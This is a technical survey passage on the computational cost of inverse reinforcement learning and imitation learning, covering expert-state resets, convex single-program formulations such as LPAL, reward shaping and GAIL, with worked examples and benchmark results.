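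The number of states is the main obstacle for economists too. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the estimator as statistically the right choice but difficult to compute. If each state variable can take 100 values, one variable gives 100 states, two give 10,000 and three give a million. A dense sweep over a million states with 4 actions takes 4 trillion multiplications. One alternative from economics treats the states' values as extra unknowns in a single constrained program.

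Another alternative, which Hotz and Miller proposed in 1993, estimates the expert's policy directly from the data and computes the soft values of following it. Sanghvi and colleagues explain that this avoids finding the optimal soft values for every candidate cost. Suppose the expert in the stay-or-go example stays half the time in the data, the cost of going is fixed at 0, and staying costs c. The soft value of following the expert's policy is then (0.693 − 0.5c)/0.55, so choosing to stay is worth 1.134 − 1.818c and choosing to go is worth 0. The two must be equal for the model to predict an even split, so c = 0.624, which is the exact answer. The method needs a good estimate of the policy, which is hard to get in a large environment because most states have few observations or none.

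### A road network with 200 million states

The Google Maps application mentioned at the start is far larger. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a road network with 200 million states and typically fewer than ten exits from each. A dense transition table for one action would have 40 quadrillion entries. Even with sparse transitions and the world split into regions for parallel training, the final model took 1.4 GPU-years to train.

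The engineers reduced the computation in the inner step in several ways. In a route-finding problem, the standard starting values carry no information except at the destination, and each sweep spreads it by only one road segment. Starting instead from the lowest possible route cost, which a shortest-path algorithm can find quickly, made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy. They gained more by simplifying the road network. Merging segments that had only one exit into the next segment and splitting junctions with unusually many exits made training 2.7 times as fast.

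They also limited how far ahead the model plans stochastically. It uses the soft recursion for the first few steps of a route and assumes the highest-reward path after that. With no soft steps, this reduces to maximum-margin planning. One step gives the choice model from Bayesian inference, and infinitely many give maximum entropy. With ten steps, the model produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than standard maximum entropy. The engineers suggest that people may also compare routes carefully only up to some distance, though the accuracy gain over the next-best method was small, at 0.4% for driving.

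A data format that stored only the existing roads, without padding, required fewer operations but was 50 times slower on the hardware used. Solving the forward pass as a linear system was faster for up to about 10,000 states but did not help with more.

### Exploring without a model

Without transition probabilities, the learner cannot perform sweeps. It has to try actions and observe the results, so the natural unit of work becomes one interaction with the environment.

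Swamy and colleagues prove that, for some undiscounted tasks lasting exactly T steps, standard inverse reinforcement learning needs a number of interactions proportional to Aᵀ to come within half of the best achievable performance. This number grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Their proof uses a tree in which the learner picks one of A branches at every node and the task ends at a leaf. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate cost function is −1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. The learner can recognise the leaf with cost −1 on arrival, but nothing along the way indicates which branches lead there, so in the worst case it has to visit every leaf. With 2 actions and 20 steps there are 1,048,576 leaves, and visiting them all takes about 21 million interactions.

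This is consistent with the earlier counts, in which the work grew only with the square of the number of states, because the number of states in the tree grows exponentially with the length of the task, reaching about 2.1 million in this case. With a known model, a single backward pass would solve it in about 2 million operations. The theorem therefore shows that the work can be exponential in the length of the task, but not that it is exponential in the number of states.

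Exploration is also feasible in theory when there are few states. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists a 2023 bound for small state spaces and deterministic experts, in which the number of interactions needed for a total error of ε grows as T³S²A/ε, ignoring logarithms. For the tree, S² alone is over 4 trillion, so the two results are consistent.

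The tree is also a very easy imitation problem. One demonstration shows the expert going left at every node, and behavioural cloning would copy the expert without any exploration. The lower bound applies to algorithms that use the demonstrations to choose costs but ignore them when searching for a policy. A learner that remembered the tree would have to search it only once, but even that search would be exponential.

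### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues propose to start the learner from states that the expert visited, instead of always from the beginning. They give two algorithms.

**Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming** works backwards in time and learns a separate policy for each time step. At step t, it does the following:

1. Put the learner in a state that the expert visited at step t.
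2. Take a random action.
3. Follow the policies already learned for the later steps until the task ends.
4. After many such trials, choose the policy for step t that keeps the learner's cost closest to the expert's, under whichever cost function separates them most.

Suppose the expert reaches the low-cost leaf of the tree. The learner starts at the expert's last junction, tries both branches and finds the leaf. It then moves back one junction, tries both branches and follows what it has already learned from there. Over 20 steps this takes 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 interactions, compared with up to 21 million without expert states.

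In general, the number of interactions needed at each step is of order

log(|Π| |C| / δ) × T³A²/ε²,

where |Π| and |C| are the numbers of candidate policies and cost functions, ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The factor A² appears because a random action is the one that a given policy would choose only one time in A, so its outcome has to count A times as much. One factor of T comes from the length of each trial, and the other two come from the range of possible total costs.

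Polynomial growth helps only when the task is long enough. For the 20-step tree with ε = 0.1, the factor T³A²/ε² is already 3.2 million per step, before including the logarithm. For a 50-step tree, which has about 10¹⁵ leaves, the bound is roughly 2 × 10¹¹ interactions over all steps, including the logarithm but leaving out unknown constants.

**No-Regret Moment Matching** learns a single policy for all time steps, which is more practical when tasks are long. In each round, the algorithm starts trials from expert states at random times, takes one random action in each, and then follows the current policy to the end. It picks a cost function that separates the learner from the expert, then updates the policy using the data from all rounds so far, so that no single round changes it too much. The bound per round is the same, but the number of rounds depends on the problem.

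Although the policy trains on partial trajectories, Swamy and colleagues recommend using complete ones to choose the cost function. If the costs at different steps vary independently, the variance of the estimate for a task of T steps is proportional to T(T − 1) with partial trajectories and 2T with complete ones. For a 100-step task, these values are 9,900 and 200.

### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

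Both algorithms can produce a policy whose total cost exceeds the expert's by εT², where ε is now the average training error per step. Swamy and colleagues show that this bound is tight by using a cliff-like environment, where one wrong action leads to a cost of 1 on every remaining step.

Suppose a task has T = 100 steps and the learner falls at the first step with probability 0.1 but is otherwise perfect. Its expected extra cost is about 10. Training from expert states rarely exposes this mistake, because only one trial in a hundred starts at the first step and the rest start from safe positions that the learner might not have reached on its own. The average training error is therefore 0.001, and a bound that grows with T² gives 0.001 × 100² = 10. If every trial started at the first step, the same policy would have a training error of 0.1, and a bound linear in T would give 0.1 × 100 =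 10.

Behavioural cloning has the same quadratic worst case, but training in the simulator exposes the learner to the consequences of its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues describe an environment with three rows, where the aim is to avoid the bottom row and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, and the later policies all go straight. Behavioural cloning would copy the expert and go straight on the first step, so any slip would leave it in the bottom row for the rest of the task. The backward algorithm would encounter the slips during its trials and learn to move up first, so that a slip only took it back to the middle.

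Their practical method, FILTER, starts each trial from an expert state with probability α and from a normal start otherwise. The extra cost is at most the smaller of εT² and ε₀T, where ε₀ is the training error from normal starts. They can't say how α affects the two errors, so it has to be chosen empirically.

The tests of FILTER used three simulated walking and running tasks and two large mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. The walking and running tasks came with 25 demonstrations each. In these tasks, the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because behavioural cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. Over 10 runs per method, FILTER found good policies with fewer interactions than an improved version of Ho and Ermon's method in 4 of the 5 environments. An even mixture of starts worked best for walking and running. In the mazes, where exploration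 is harder, starting every trial from an expert state worked better.

The maze results depended on the expert's recorded actions as well as on resets. FILTER and the baseline both began with a short period of behavioural cloning, and both trained on the expert's actions alongside their own. The comparison between them is still fair, but some of the same researchers later found that FILTER made no progress in the mazes without the expert's actions.

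A larger limitation is that the learner needs a simulator that can start from any state. Most simulators can do this, but a physical robot can't begin an experiment mid-stride at full speed.

### Why it is enough to match the expert

Dual ascent requires the inner step to find the best policy under the current cost. An algorithm that starts from expert states can't guarantee this, because its performance is guaranteed only relative to policies that visit similar states, and the best policy for the current cost may visit different ones. Swamy and colleagues initially concluded from this that expert resets would not work when the cost player updates gradually, but they later corrected this in the paper.

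The inner step only needs to find a policy that does about as well as the expert under the current cost. They call this an expert-competitive response. Write J(π, c) for the total cost of policy π under cost function c, and E for the expert. Suppose that in each of N rounds the learner's policy πᵢ satisfies

J(πᵢ, cᵢ) − J(E, cᵢ) ≤ ε.

The cost player uses a no-regret algorithm, so its choices c₁, c₂, … separate the learner from the expert almost as well, on average, as any fixed cost function would. This includes the true cost c*, provided it is one of the candidates. Therefore

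average of [ J(πᵢ, c*) − J(E, c*) ] ≤ average of [ J(πᵢ, cᵢ) − J(E, cᵢ) ] + R/N ≤ ε + R/N,

where R is the cost player's total regret. R/N shrinks towards zero with more rounds, so the mixture of all the policies does nearly as well as the expert under the true cost, even if no πᵢ was optimal for its cᵢ.

This guarantee covers the policy but not the recovered cost. Suppose dual ascent on the stay-or-go example starts with both costs at zero, and the inner step returns the expert's own policy, which is expert-competitive under every cost. The learner's visits match the expert's, so the violation is zero and the costs never change. The imitation is perfect, but the recovered cost of staying is 0 instead of 0.624. The gradient formula from the previous section holds only when the inner step finds the true minimiser, so anyone who wants the cost still has to solve the inner problem properly.

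### Using expert data without resets

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that the learner only has to compete with the expert on average over the rounds, not in every round. This weaker requirement makes it possible to use reinforcement learning algorithms that need no resets in the real environment.

Their simpler method, HyPE, adds the expert's recorded transitions to the learner's own experience when it estimates the value of each action. The expert's data include good states, so the learner has less to find by trial and error. The learner's own data keep the estimates accurate in states the expert never visited. With M inner updates, the error from the inner step shrinks as T²/√M, but this guarantee relies on fairly strong assumptions about the environment and the class of value functions.

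HyPER, their other method, fits a model of the environment to the learner's and expert's data and then resets the learner to expert states inside the model. It uses the real environment only to test policies and collect data for the model. But errors in the model can also grow with the square of the horizon.

In simulated locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations, HyPE and HyPER both learned faster than FILTER, and the gap was larger in harder environments. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because FILTER uses only the expert's states, while their methods also use its actions. In the more demanding maze tasks, HyPE did worse than behavioural cloning unless it could use resets in the real environment. HyPER beat behavioural cloning without real resets, and with about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets needed.

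Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER when a resettable simulator is available. FILTER has the strongest guarantees and works even if the demonstrations don't include the expert's actions. HyPER suits a physical robot with predictable dynamics better, especially one that has to learn several tasks in the same place, because the tasks can share a model. HyPE has the fewest requirements of the three.

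*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) goes further by removing the loop and training each component only once. The method relies on the idea that demonstrations already contain information about which nearby actions the expert would have liked more or less.

### Experts that the learner cannot copy

Starting from the expert's states is less helpful if the learner can't reach them. For example, a robot might practise putting a basketball through the hoop from just below the rim when it can't jump that high. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, perhaps because they have a different body or see less of their surroundings.

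They cite a lower bound for this setting that holds even if the learner can reset the environment to any state and knows the true reward. In the worst case, finding a good policy takes a number of queries proportional to the number of candidate policies, which can be as large as 2ᵀ. As in the tree, the environments used to prove the bound have exponentially many states.

An efficient algorithm therefore needs another assumption. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume that, in the states the expert visits, the learner's candidate policies can improve on its current policy almost as much as unrestricted actions could. The loss from being unable to copy the expert then grows only linearly with the horizon.

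They also propose starting from states that a feasible policy would visit. These can come from other data, such as mediocre demonstrations by a robot of the same type. In a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route, this was the only interactive method that learned to reach the goal. The result is somewhat optimistic, because the extra data in the main experiments came from the best policy available to the learner, which is what it was trying to find. In another test they changed the robot's limb lengths. FILTER couldn't run in that test because a robot can't take up the exact pose of a differently shaped body.

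### Shaping the cost to shorten planning

All of these methods change where the learner searches. One can also change the cost so that it doesn't need to look as far ahead. Potential shaping picks a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replaces the cost with

c′(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Every choice of Φ therefore gives the same optimal policies, but some choices make them much easier to find.

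In the stay-or-go example, suppose staying costs 1 and going costs 3. The optimal policy is to go at once, but an agent that looked only one step ahead would stay, because 1 is less than 3. Now give state A a potential of 3, its lowest achievable total cost, and give the end of the episode a potential of 0. The shaped cost of staying is 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 3 = 0.7 and that of going is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0, so an agent that looks only one step ahead now goes too.

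But computing this potential means solving the planning problem. In *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) use a potential halfway between the optimal value of a state and the value of taking the best action there and then acting at random. The second value is much easier to estimate, but the first still requires solving the planning problem. They tested this potential on a 5-by-5 grid, with the optimal values computed in advance. Over 500 runs, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster on average with the shaped reward than with the original one. With a reward recovered by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the same algorithm got stuck and never reached the goal, although that reward had the same optimal policy.

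Cooke and colleagues state that their procedure does not yet reduce the computation needed for inverse reinforcement learning. They hope that future algorithms will update the potential each round, using the latest value estimates. With a known model and repeated sweeps, this would bring no benefit beyond starting from the previous round's values, because shaping the cost and starting from zero gives exactly the same policy after every sweep as keeping the original cost and starting from the potential. Any further saving would have to come in problems without a model, where a trial-and-error learner gets useful feedback sooner.

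## Solving small problems as a single program

If the transition probabilities are known and the state space is small, the inner loop is optional, because a convex solver can find the costs and the soft values together as unknowns of one problem.

### Costs and soft values together

The dual derived earlier put prices on the matching constraints but left the flow constraints in force, so evaluating it at any cost meant solving a planning problem. We can price the flow constraints too, with a multiplier V(s) for each state. The Lagrangian becomes

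L(ρ, c, V) = −H̄(ρ) + Σₛ,ₐ c(s,a) [ ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ] + Σₛ V(s) [ Σₐ ρ(s,a) − p₀(s) − γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′) ].

The only remaining restriction on ρ is that it can't be negative. Write ρ(s,a) as d(s) π(a | s), where d(s) is the total number of visits to s, and let Q(s,a) = −c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′), as before. Collecting terms gives

L = −Σₛ p₀(s) V(s) − Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) c(s,a) + Σₛ d(s) { V(s) − Σₐ π(a | s) [ Q(s,a) − log π(a | s) ] }.

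We minimise over π first. The sum over actions is the same one that led to the soft Bellman recursion, and its largest value is log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). The braces therefore shrink to V(s) − log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). If this is negative in some state, adding visits there lowers L without limit. If it is never negative, the best choice is d(s) = 0 and the last term vanishes. The dual problem is therefore

maximise −Σₛ p₀(s) V(s) − Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) c(s,a)
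subject to V(s) ≥ log Σₐ exp( −c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) ) for every s.

The objective is linear, and the log-sum-exp of linear functions is convex, so this is a convex program in c and V jointly. Ying and Zhu (2020), in *A Note on Optimization Formulations of Markov Decision Processes*, derive the same constraint for planning with a known reward. Treating the cost as unknown and adding the expert's term turns their program into one for inverse reinforcement learning. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, found a similar link between entropy and the Bellman equations for average rewards.

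The constraint is an inequality, but it holds with equality at the optimum in every state the agent can reach. Ying and Zhu argue this for an objective that gives every state a positive weight. If V(s) were larger than necessary, lowering it slightly would improve the objective and keep every other constraint satisfied, because V appears on the right-hand sides only with positive weights. If the start distribution omits some states, lowering V in one of them loosens the constraints on the states that precede it, so V can be lowered there too, and so on back to a possible starting state, where the objective improves.

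For any fixed c, the best V is the soft value, and the objective equals the dual function g(c). The program has the same solutions as dual ascent, but the solver doesn't have to compute exact soft values for costs it is about to discard.

In the stay-or-go example, with the cost of going fixed at 0, the program is

maximise −V − 0.909c
subject to V ≥ log( exp(−c + 0.9V) + 1 ).

The pair c = 0.624, V = 0.693 satisfies the constraint with equality and gives −1.260, the optimal value found earlier. Raising V to 1 at the same cost is allowed, because the right side is then only 0.841, but the objective falls to −1.567. To confirm that no other pair does better, let μ be the multiplier on the constraint and p the learner's chance of staying. Setting the derivatives with respect to V and c to zero gives

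μ (1 − 0.9p) = 1 and μp = 0.909,

so p = 0.5 and μ = 1.818. The multiplier is the number of discounted visits to A. Solvers usually report multipliers along with the solution, so one run gives the cost, the soft values and the learner's occupancy measure.

Writing the cost c(s,a) as a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s,a), keeps the program convex and reduces the unknowns to one per state plus one per feature. If noisy occupancy estimates violate the flow constraints, the program is unbounded, as is the dual function. A quadratic penalty on the costs prevents this.

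### Costs that depend only on the state

If both actions in a state must have the same cost, even the constraints disappear. At the optimum V(s) equals the log-sum-exp, so each choice of V determines the cost:

c(s) = log Σₐ exp( γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) ) − V(s).

Substituting this into the objective leaves an unconstrained concave function of V. In the example, the solver would maximise 0.818V − 1.818 log( exp(0.9V) + 1 ). The maximum is at V = 0, which gives both actions a cost of 0.693, one of the equally good pairs found earlier.

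Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, applied this idea to a special class of problems. The agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and incurs a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those probabilities and the ones the system would follow if left alone. Their algorithm, OptV, fits the state values to observed transitions by Newton's method, then computes the costs from those values. On grid worlds, it gave the same result as the maximum entropy method about 20 times faster.

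The grid worlds were ordinary decision processes, so OptV had to approximate them. Given exact visit frequencies, its policy had a cost 6% above the optimum on the smallest grid and 0.3% above it on a larger one. Features are also less convenient in OptV, because a weighted sum of features for V does not correspond to a weighted sum for the cost. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore suggest learning V first and then fitting the cost features by regression.

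### The apprenticeship linear program

Someone who only wants a policy can solve a simpler program. The method of Syed and colleagues, called LPAL, keeps the occupancy measure as the unknown and leaves out the entropy term. Suppose there are k known cost features φ₁, …, φₖ, and that the true cost is a weighted sum of them with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Let μ̂ᵢ be the expert's estimated total of feature i. With costs in place of rewards, the program is

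minimise B
subject to Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) φᵢ(s,a) − μ̂ᵢ ≤ B for every feature i,
the flow constraints, and ρ(s,a) ≥ 0.

B is the largest amount by which the learner exceeds the expert on any feature. With S states and A actions, the program has SA + 1 variables, k feature constraints, S flow constraints and SA non-negativity constraints. Dividing each optimal occupancy by the total visits to its state gives a stationary policy. Copying the expert always achieves B = 0, so if the feature estimates are exact, this policy's true cost is at most the expert's.

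With stays and goes as the two features, the program returns the expert's occupancies, (0.909, 0.909), and B = 0, because any other point on the segment has more of one feature than the expert. The multipliers on the two feature constraints are 0.091 and 0.909. These are valid weights, but they give going exactly ten times the cost of staying, so every policy has the same total cost. LPAL therefore finds the right policy but not a cost function that explains it.

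Syed and colleagues compared LPAL with Syed and Schapire's MWAL, which solves a planning problem in every round. They used grid worlds in which each feature marked one region. The table shows the average time each algorithm took to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's value. For MWAL, it lists the time of the fastest of three versions on each grid.

| Grid | Features | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
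| 16 × 16 | 64 | 1.5 s | 5.8 s |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 8.6 s | 35 s |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 589 s | 1,470 s |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 11 s | 1,128 s |

The speed advantage was modest with 64 features and about a hundredfold with 2,304. It came from calling the solver only once. A version of MWAL that solved the planning problem with a linear program in every round took more than eight hours on the largest grid.

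The experts in these tests were optimal, but in a driving simulator Syed and colleagues used three experts that were each optimal on one feature (speed, avoiding collisions or staying on the road) and mediocre on the other two. LPAL matched each expert on its own criterion. When the true weights were drawn at random, LPAL's policies beat the experts but did worse than MWAL's. For the expert that stayed on the road, the average values were 7.49 for the expert, 8.12 for LPAL and 9.74 for MWAL.

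Syed and colleagues attribute this to ties. No policy can beat an expert on a feature where the expert is already optimal, so the best possible B is 0. Every policy that is at least as good as the expert on all three features achieves a B of 0, and the solver may return any of them. A second linear program could choose among these policies by minimising the average of the features while holding B at its optimum.

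Mismatch can be measured in ways other than by the worst feature. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) gives a more general version, also a single convex program over occupancy measures with the same flow and non-negativity constraints.

Ng and Russell's linear program returns a reward function and is now easy to run with standard software. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) wrote it as a short script for CVXPY, a Python package that passes convex problems to existing solvers. The script took 1.65 seconds on a 16-by-16 grid, and the optimal policy for the recovered reward agreed with the expert in 94% of states. They say that other inverse reinforcement learning algorithms generally take minutes at this scale. However, LPAL took 1.5 seconds on a grid of the same size in 2008, although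 it returned only a policy.

Their script requires the expert's action in every state. A recorded trajectory may contain conflicting actions for the same state, for example because the agent pursued several goals in turn, and the program is then likely to return a reward of zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the trajectory wherever the goal changes and solve a separate program for each piece. In their test, they supplied the splitting points themselves.

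### The debate in economics

Economists have argued about whether a single program is faster. Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, proposed one as an alternative to Rust's nested fixed point algorithm. Their solver adjusts the cost parameters and the state values together to maximise the likelihood of the observed decisions, subject to the Bellman equations. Both approaches give the same estimates. The single program saves computation because its constraints need not hold until the final iteration, as Zhang (2014) notes in *Constrained Optimization Approach to Estimation of Structural Models*.

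Su and Judd's simulations on the bus-engine problem showed that the single program could be much faster than the nested algorithm. Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Comment on “Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models”* that the nested algorithm in that comparison had solved its inner problem by sweeps alone. Rust, who co-wrote the comment, had originally combined sweeps with Newton steps. When they repeated the comparison with Rust's version, the two approaches were similar in speed and numerical performance.

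Much of the difference comes from the discount factor, because sweeps converge slowly when γ is close to 1 and Newton's method does not. The same applies to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards, which Sanghvi and colleagues showed is equivalent to Rust's method. On a small problem, a better inner solver may therefore provide much of the speed gained by using a single program.

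Su and Judd's constraints require V to equal a log-sum-exp, which does not define a convex set, so a general-purpose solver could stop at a local optimum. The maximum-entropy program avoids this by using an inequality, but it relies on the estimated occupancies satisfying the flow constraints, or on a penalty to compensate when they do not.

### When the dynamics are unknown but linear

Some problems have enough structure to be solved without a known model. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) recovers both the dynamics and the cost function from a single trajectory. It assumes that the state x changes at a rate Ax + Bu, where u is the control, and that the expert minimises the integral of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. All four matrices are unknown.

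The best control for such a problem is a fixed linear rule, u = −Kx. Yu and colleagues first estimate K from the recorded states and controls by least squares, which works only if the expert is optimal and the trajectory varies enough to determine K. Even with K known, the optimality condition (the Riccati equation) contains products of unknown matrices, including AᵀP, where P describes the optimal cost from each state. Treating AᵀP as a single unknown makes the equations linear. The remaining constraints, that certain matrices be positive definite or semidefinite, are convex.

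The convex method then solves the dual of this problem, updating three blocks of multipliers in turn. Each update has a closed form, so there is no inner loop, and the error in the dual objective after k rounds is at most proportional to 1/k. In a simulation with three state variables and two controls, the method took 19 rounds and 0.3 seconds, while a general method that differentiates through the control problem took 2,000 rounds and 98.4 seconds. The convex method reproduced the trajectory more accurately in 72 of 100 random systems.

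However, the recovered cost may be very different from the expert's. Suppose x is a single number, the expert uses u = −x, and x shrinks at a rate of 2x. Two explanations fit perfectly:

- x changes at a rate of −x + u, and the expert minimises the integral of 3x² + u²;
- x changes at a rate of −1.5x + 0.5u, and the expert minimises the integral of 7x² + u².

In the second explanation, the expert cares more than twice as much about x, relative to control effort, but its controls are less effective. Yu and colleagues aim only to find one of the equivalent explanations, which is enough to reproduce the behaviour but not to predict what the expert would do with different controls.

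They leave noisy and suboptimal experts to future work. Noise could be a serious problem, because the method uses repeated time derivatives of the trajectory, which amplify measurement errors. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related problem in discrete time, where an inaccurate estimate of K can mean that no cost satisfies the constraints exactly. It handles this by relaxing the constraint that the recovered cost must reproduce K.

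### Where a single program stops working

The number of states is usually the first obstacle. At each step, a standard interior-point solver factors a matrix with at least one row per state. With a million states and dense transitions, the matrix would have a trillion entries and take up 8 terabytes. Sparse transitions help, but factoring fills in many of the zeros. A sweep only needs the transition probabilities and one value per state. The road network in Google Maps, with 200 million states, is far too large for such a solver.

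When the state space is continuous, the program has infinitely many constraints. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) handles this by writing the cost and the value function as weighted sums of chosen basis functions and enforcing only a random sample of the constraints. The result depends on how well the basis functions represent the true value function. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, standard solvers suit problems with known, finite dynamics, while large state spaces require sampling or function approximation.

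When the transition probabilities are unknown, replacing the average soft value of the next state in each constraint with a single observed outcome introduces a bias. Suppose one action is worth 0 and another is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2. Both are worth 0 on average, so the correct log-sum-exp is log 2 ≈ 0.693. Using one sampled outcome gives either 2.127 or 0.127, which average 1.127. The constraint is therefore too strict on average, and collecting more single samples doesn't remove the bias. Estimating the transition probabilities first removes it, given enough data, but this is only practical when there are few states.

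Non-linear cost models remove the guarantee of a global optimum. If a neural network produces the costs, the constraints are no longer convex in its parameters. Dual ascent loses the guarantee too, but it needs only the network's gradient, which takes little computation, while a single program would have to handle the network's parameters and every state's constraint together. One could instead solve the convex program for a table of costs and train a network to reproduce it. But small errors in the fitted costs can add up over many steps, so the optimal policy under the network's costs may not match the expert's.

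## Replacing the full inner solve with partial policy updates

Dual ascent can work with an approximate inner step, because a policy that is close to optimal for the current costs still gives a useful direction for changing them. A method can therefore alternate between improving the policy a little and adjusting the costs, without solving a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round.

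### How exact the inner step must be

Suppose the inner step stops early and returns an occupancy measure ρ̂ whose Lagrangian L(ρ̂, c) is at most ε above the minimum, g(c). Then for any other cost c′,

g(c′) ≤ L(ρ̂, c′)

= L(ρ̂, c) + Σₛ,ₐ [ ρ̂(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ] [ c′(s,a) − c(s,a) ]

≤ g(c) + ε + Σₛ,ₐ [ ρ̂(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ] [ c′(s,a) − c(s,a) ].

This is the earlier argument for the gradient formula, except that stopping early adds ε in the last line. The violation ρ̂ − ρ_E is then an ε-supergradient of g, and at ε = 0 it is the ordinary gradient.

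Now let c′ be an optimal cost c*. If g(c) is more than ε below the maximum, the last sum must be positive, so a small enough step along the violation brings the costs closer to c*. With a constant step size α, the best dual value found in K rounds is within

ε + ‖c₀ − c*‖²/(2αK) + αG²/2

of the maximum, where c₀ is the starting cost and G is the largest size of the violation. More rounds and smaller steps shrink the last two terms, but not ε.

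In the stay-or-go example, the dual value can stay below its maximum by the full ε. This happens in the earlier case where the inner step returned the expert's own policy and the costs stayed at zero. The Lagrangian was −1.260 and its minimum was −1.802, so ε = 0.542.

A small ε also allows an error larger than ε in the violation, because the Lagrangian is flat near its minimum. When the cost is zero, a policy 0.001 worse than optimal can give a violation that is off by about 0.13 discounted stays.

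A policy that was optimal before a small change in cost is still nearly optimal afterwards. By the envelope theorem, its suboptimality scales with the square of the change, so partial updates can keep the policy nearly optimal if the cost changes slowly.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), does not try to keep the policy optimal for the current costs. It starts with a random policy network and a random discriminator network, whose output D is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. Each round has three steps:

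1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator to increase the average of log D over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's.
3. Take one step on the policy to lower its expected discounted sum of log D, minus λ times its causal entropy.

In the third step, GAIL estimates the discounted sum of log D that follows each recorded action and makes actions with low sums more likely. It makes this update with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one. This limit stops a noisy estimate from changing the policy too much.

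As derived earlier, the method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures when the discriminator is ideal. But the discriminator's cost only corrects the current policy. The table shows the cost an ideal discriminator would assign to staying once before going in the stay-or-go example.

| Learner's chance of staying | Extra cost of staying, from the discriminator |
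|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.545 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.677 |

The dual optimum is 0.624 regardless of the learner's policy, but the discriminator's cost changes with that policy and even has the opposite sign when the learner stays too rarely. A learner that fully minimised the discriminator's cost would always go in the first row and always stay in the last. GAIL therefore needs small policy steps to converge, and these steps also save computation. Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a local cost function.

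The table counts visits to the "episode over" state. If a program leaves that state out, the state's cost is zero while the cost everywhere else, log D, is negative, so ending an episode looks worse than continuing. For a learner that already matches the expert, going would have a total cost of −0.693 and staying forever a total of −6.93, so GAIL would push the learner away from the expert's behaviour. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that biases of this kind can greatly improve the scores of adversarial methods on some tasks. In their comparisons, they learned a reward for ended episodes in every method.

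Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to humanoid locomotion. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true costs and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two methods that match hand-chosen features, using the same policy network throughout. Every method had the same number of interactions with the environment except cloning, which uses none.

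GAIL almost always achieved at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder physics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. It reached expert level on the humanoid at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning stayed under 60%. The feature-matching methods did worse than a random policy on a four-legged robot. But cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, which involves moving a simulated arm to a target.

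| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

With four demonstrations, GAIL's score on Reacher was worse than the −43.2 of a random policy. A small entropy bonus raised it to −32.4.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. The smallest humanoid dataset had about 4,000 state-action pairs, while training used 75 million. GAIL removes the repeated inner solve, but Ho and Ermon say the whole run still takes about as much interaction as TRPO needed to train the expert from the true cost, which is one ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

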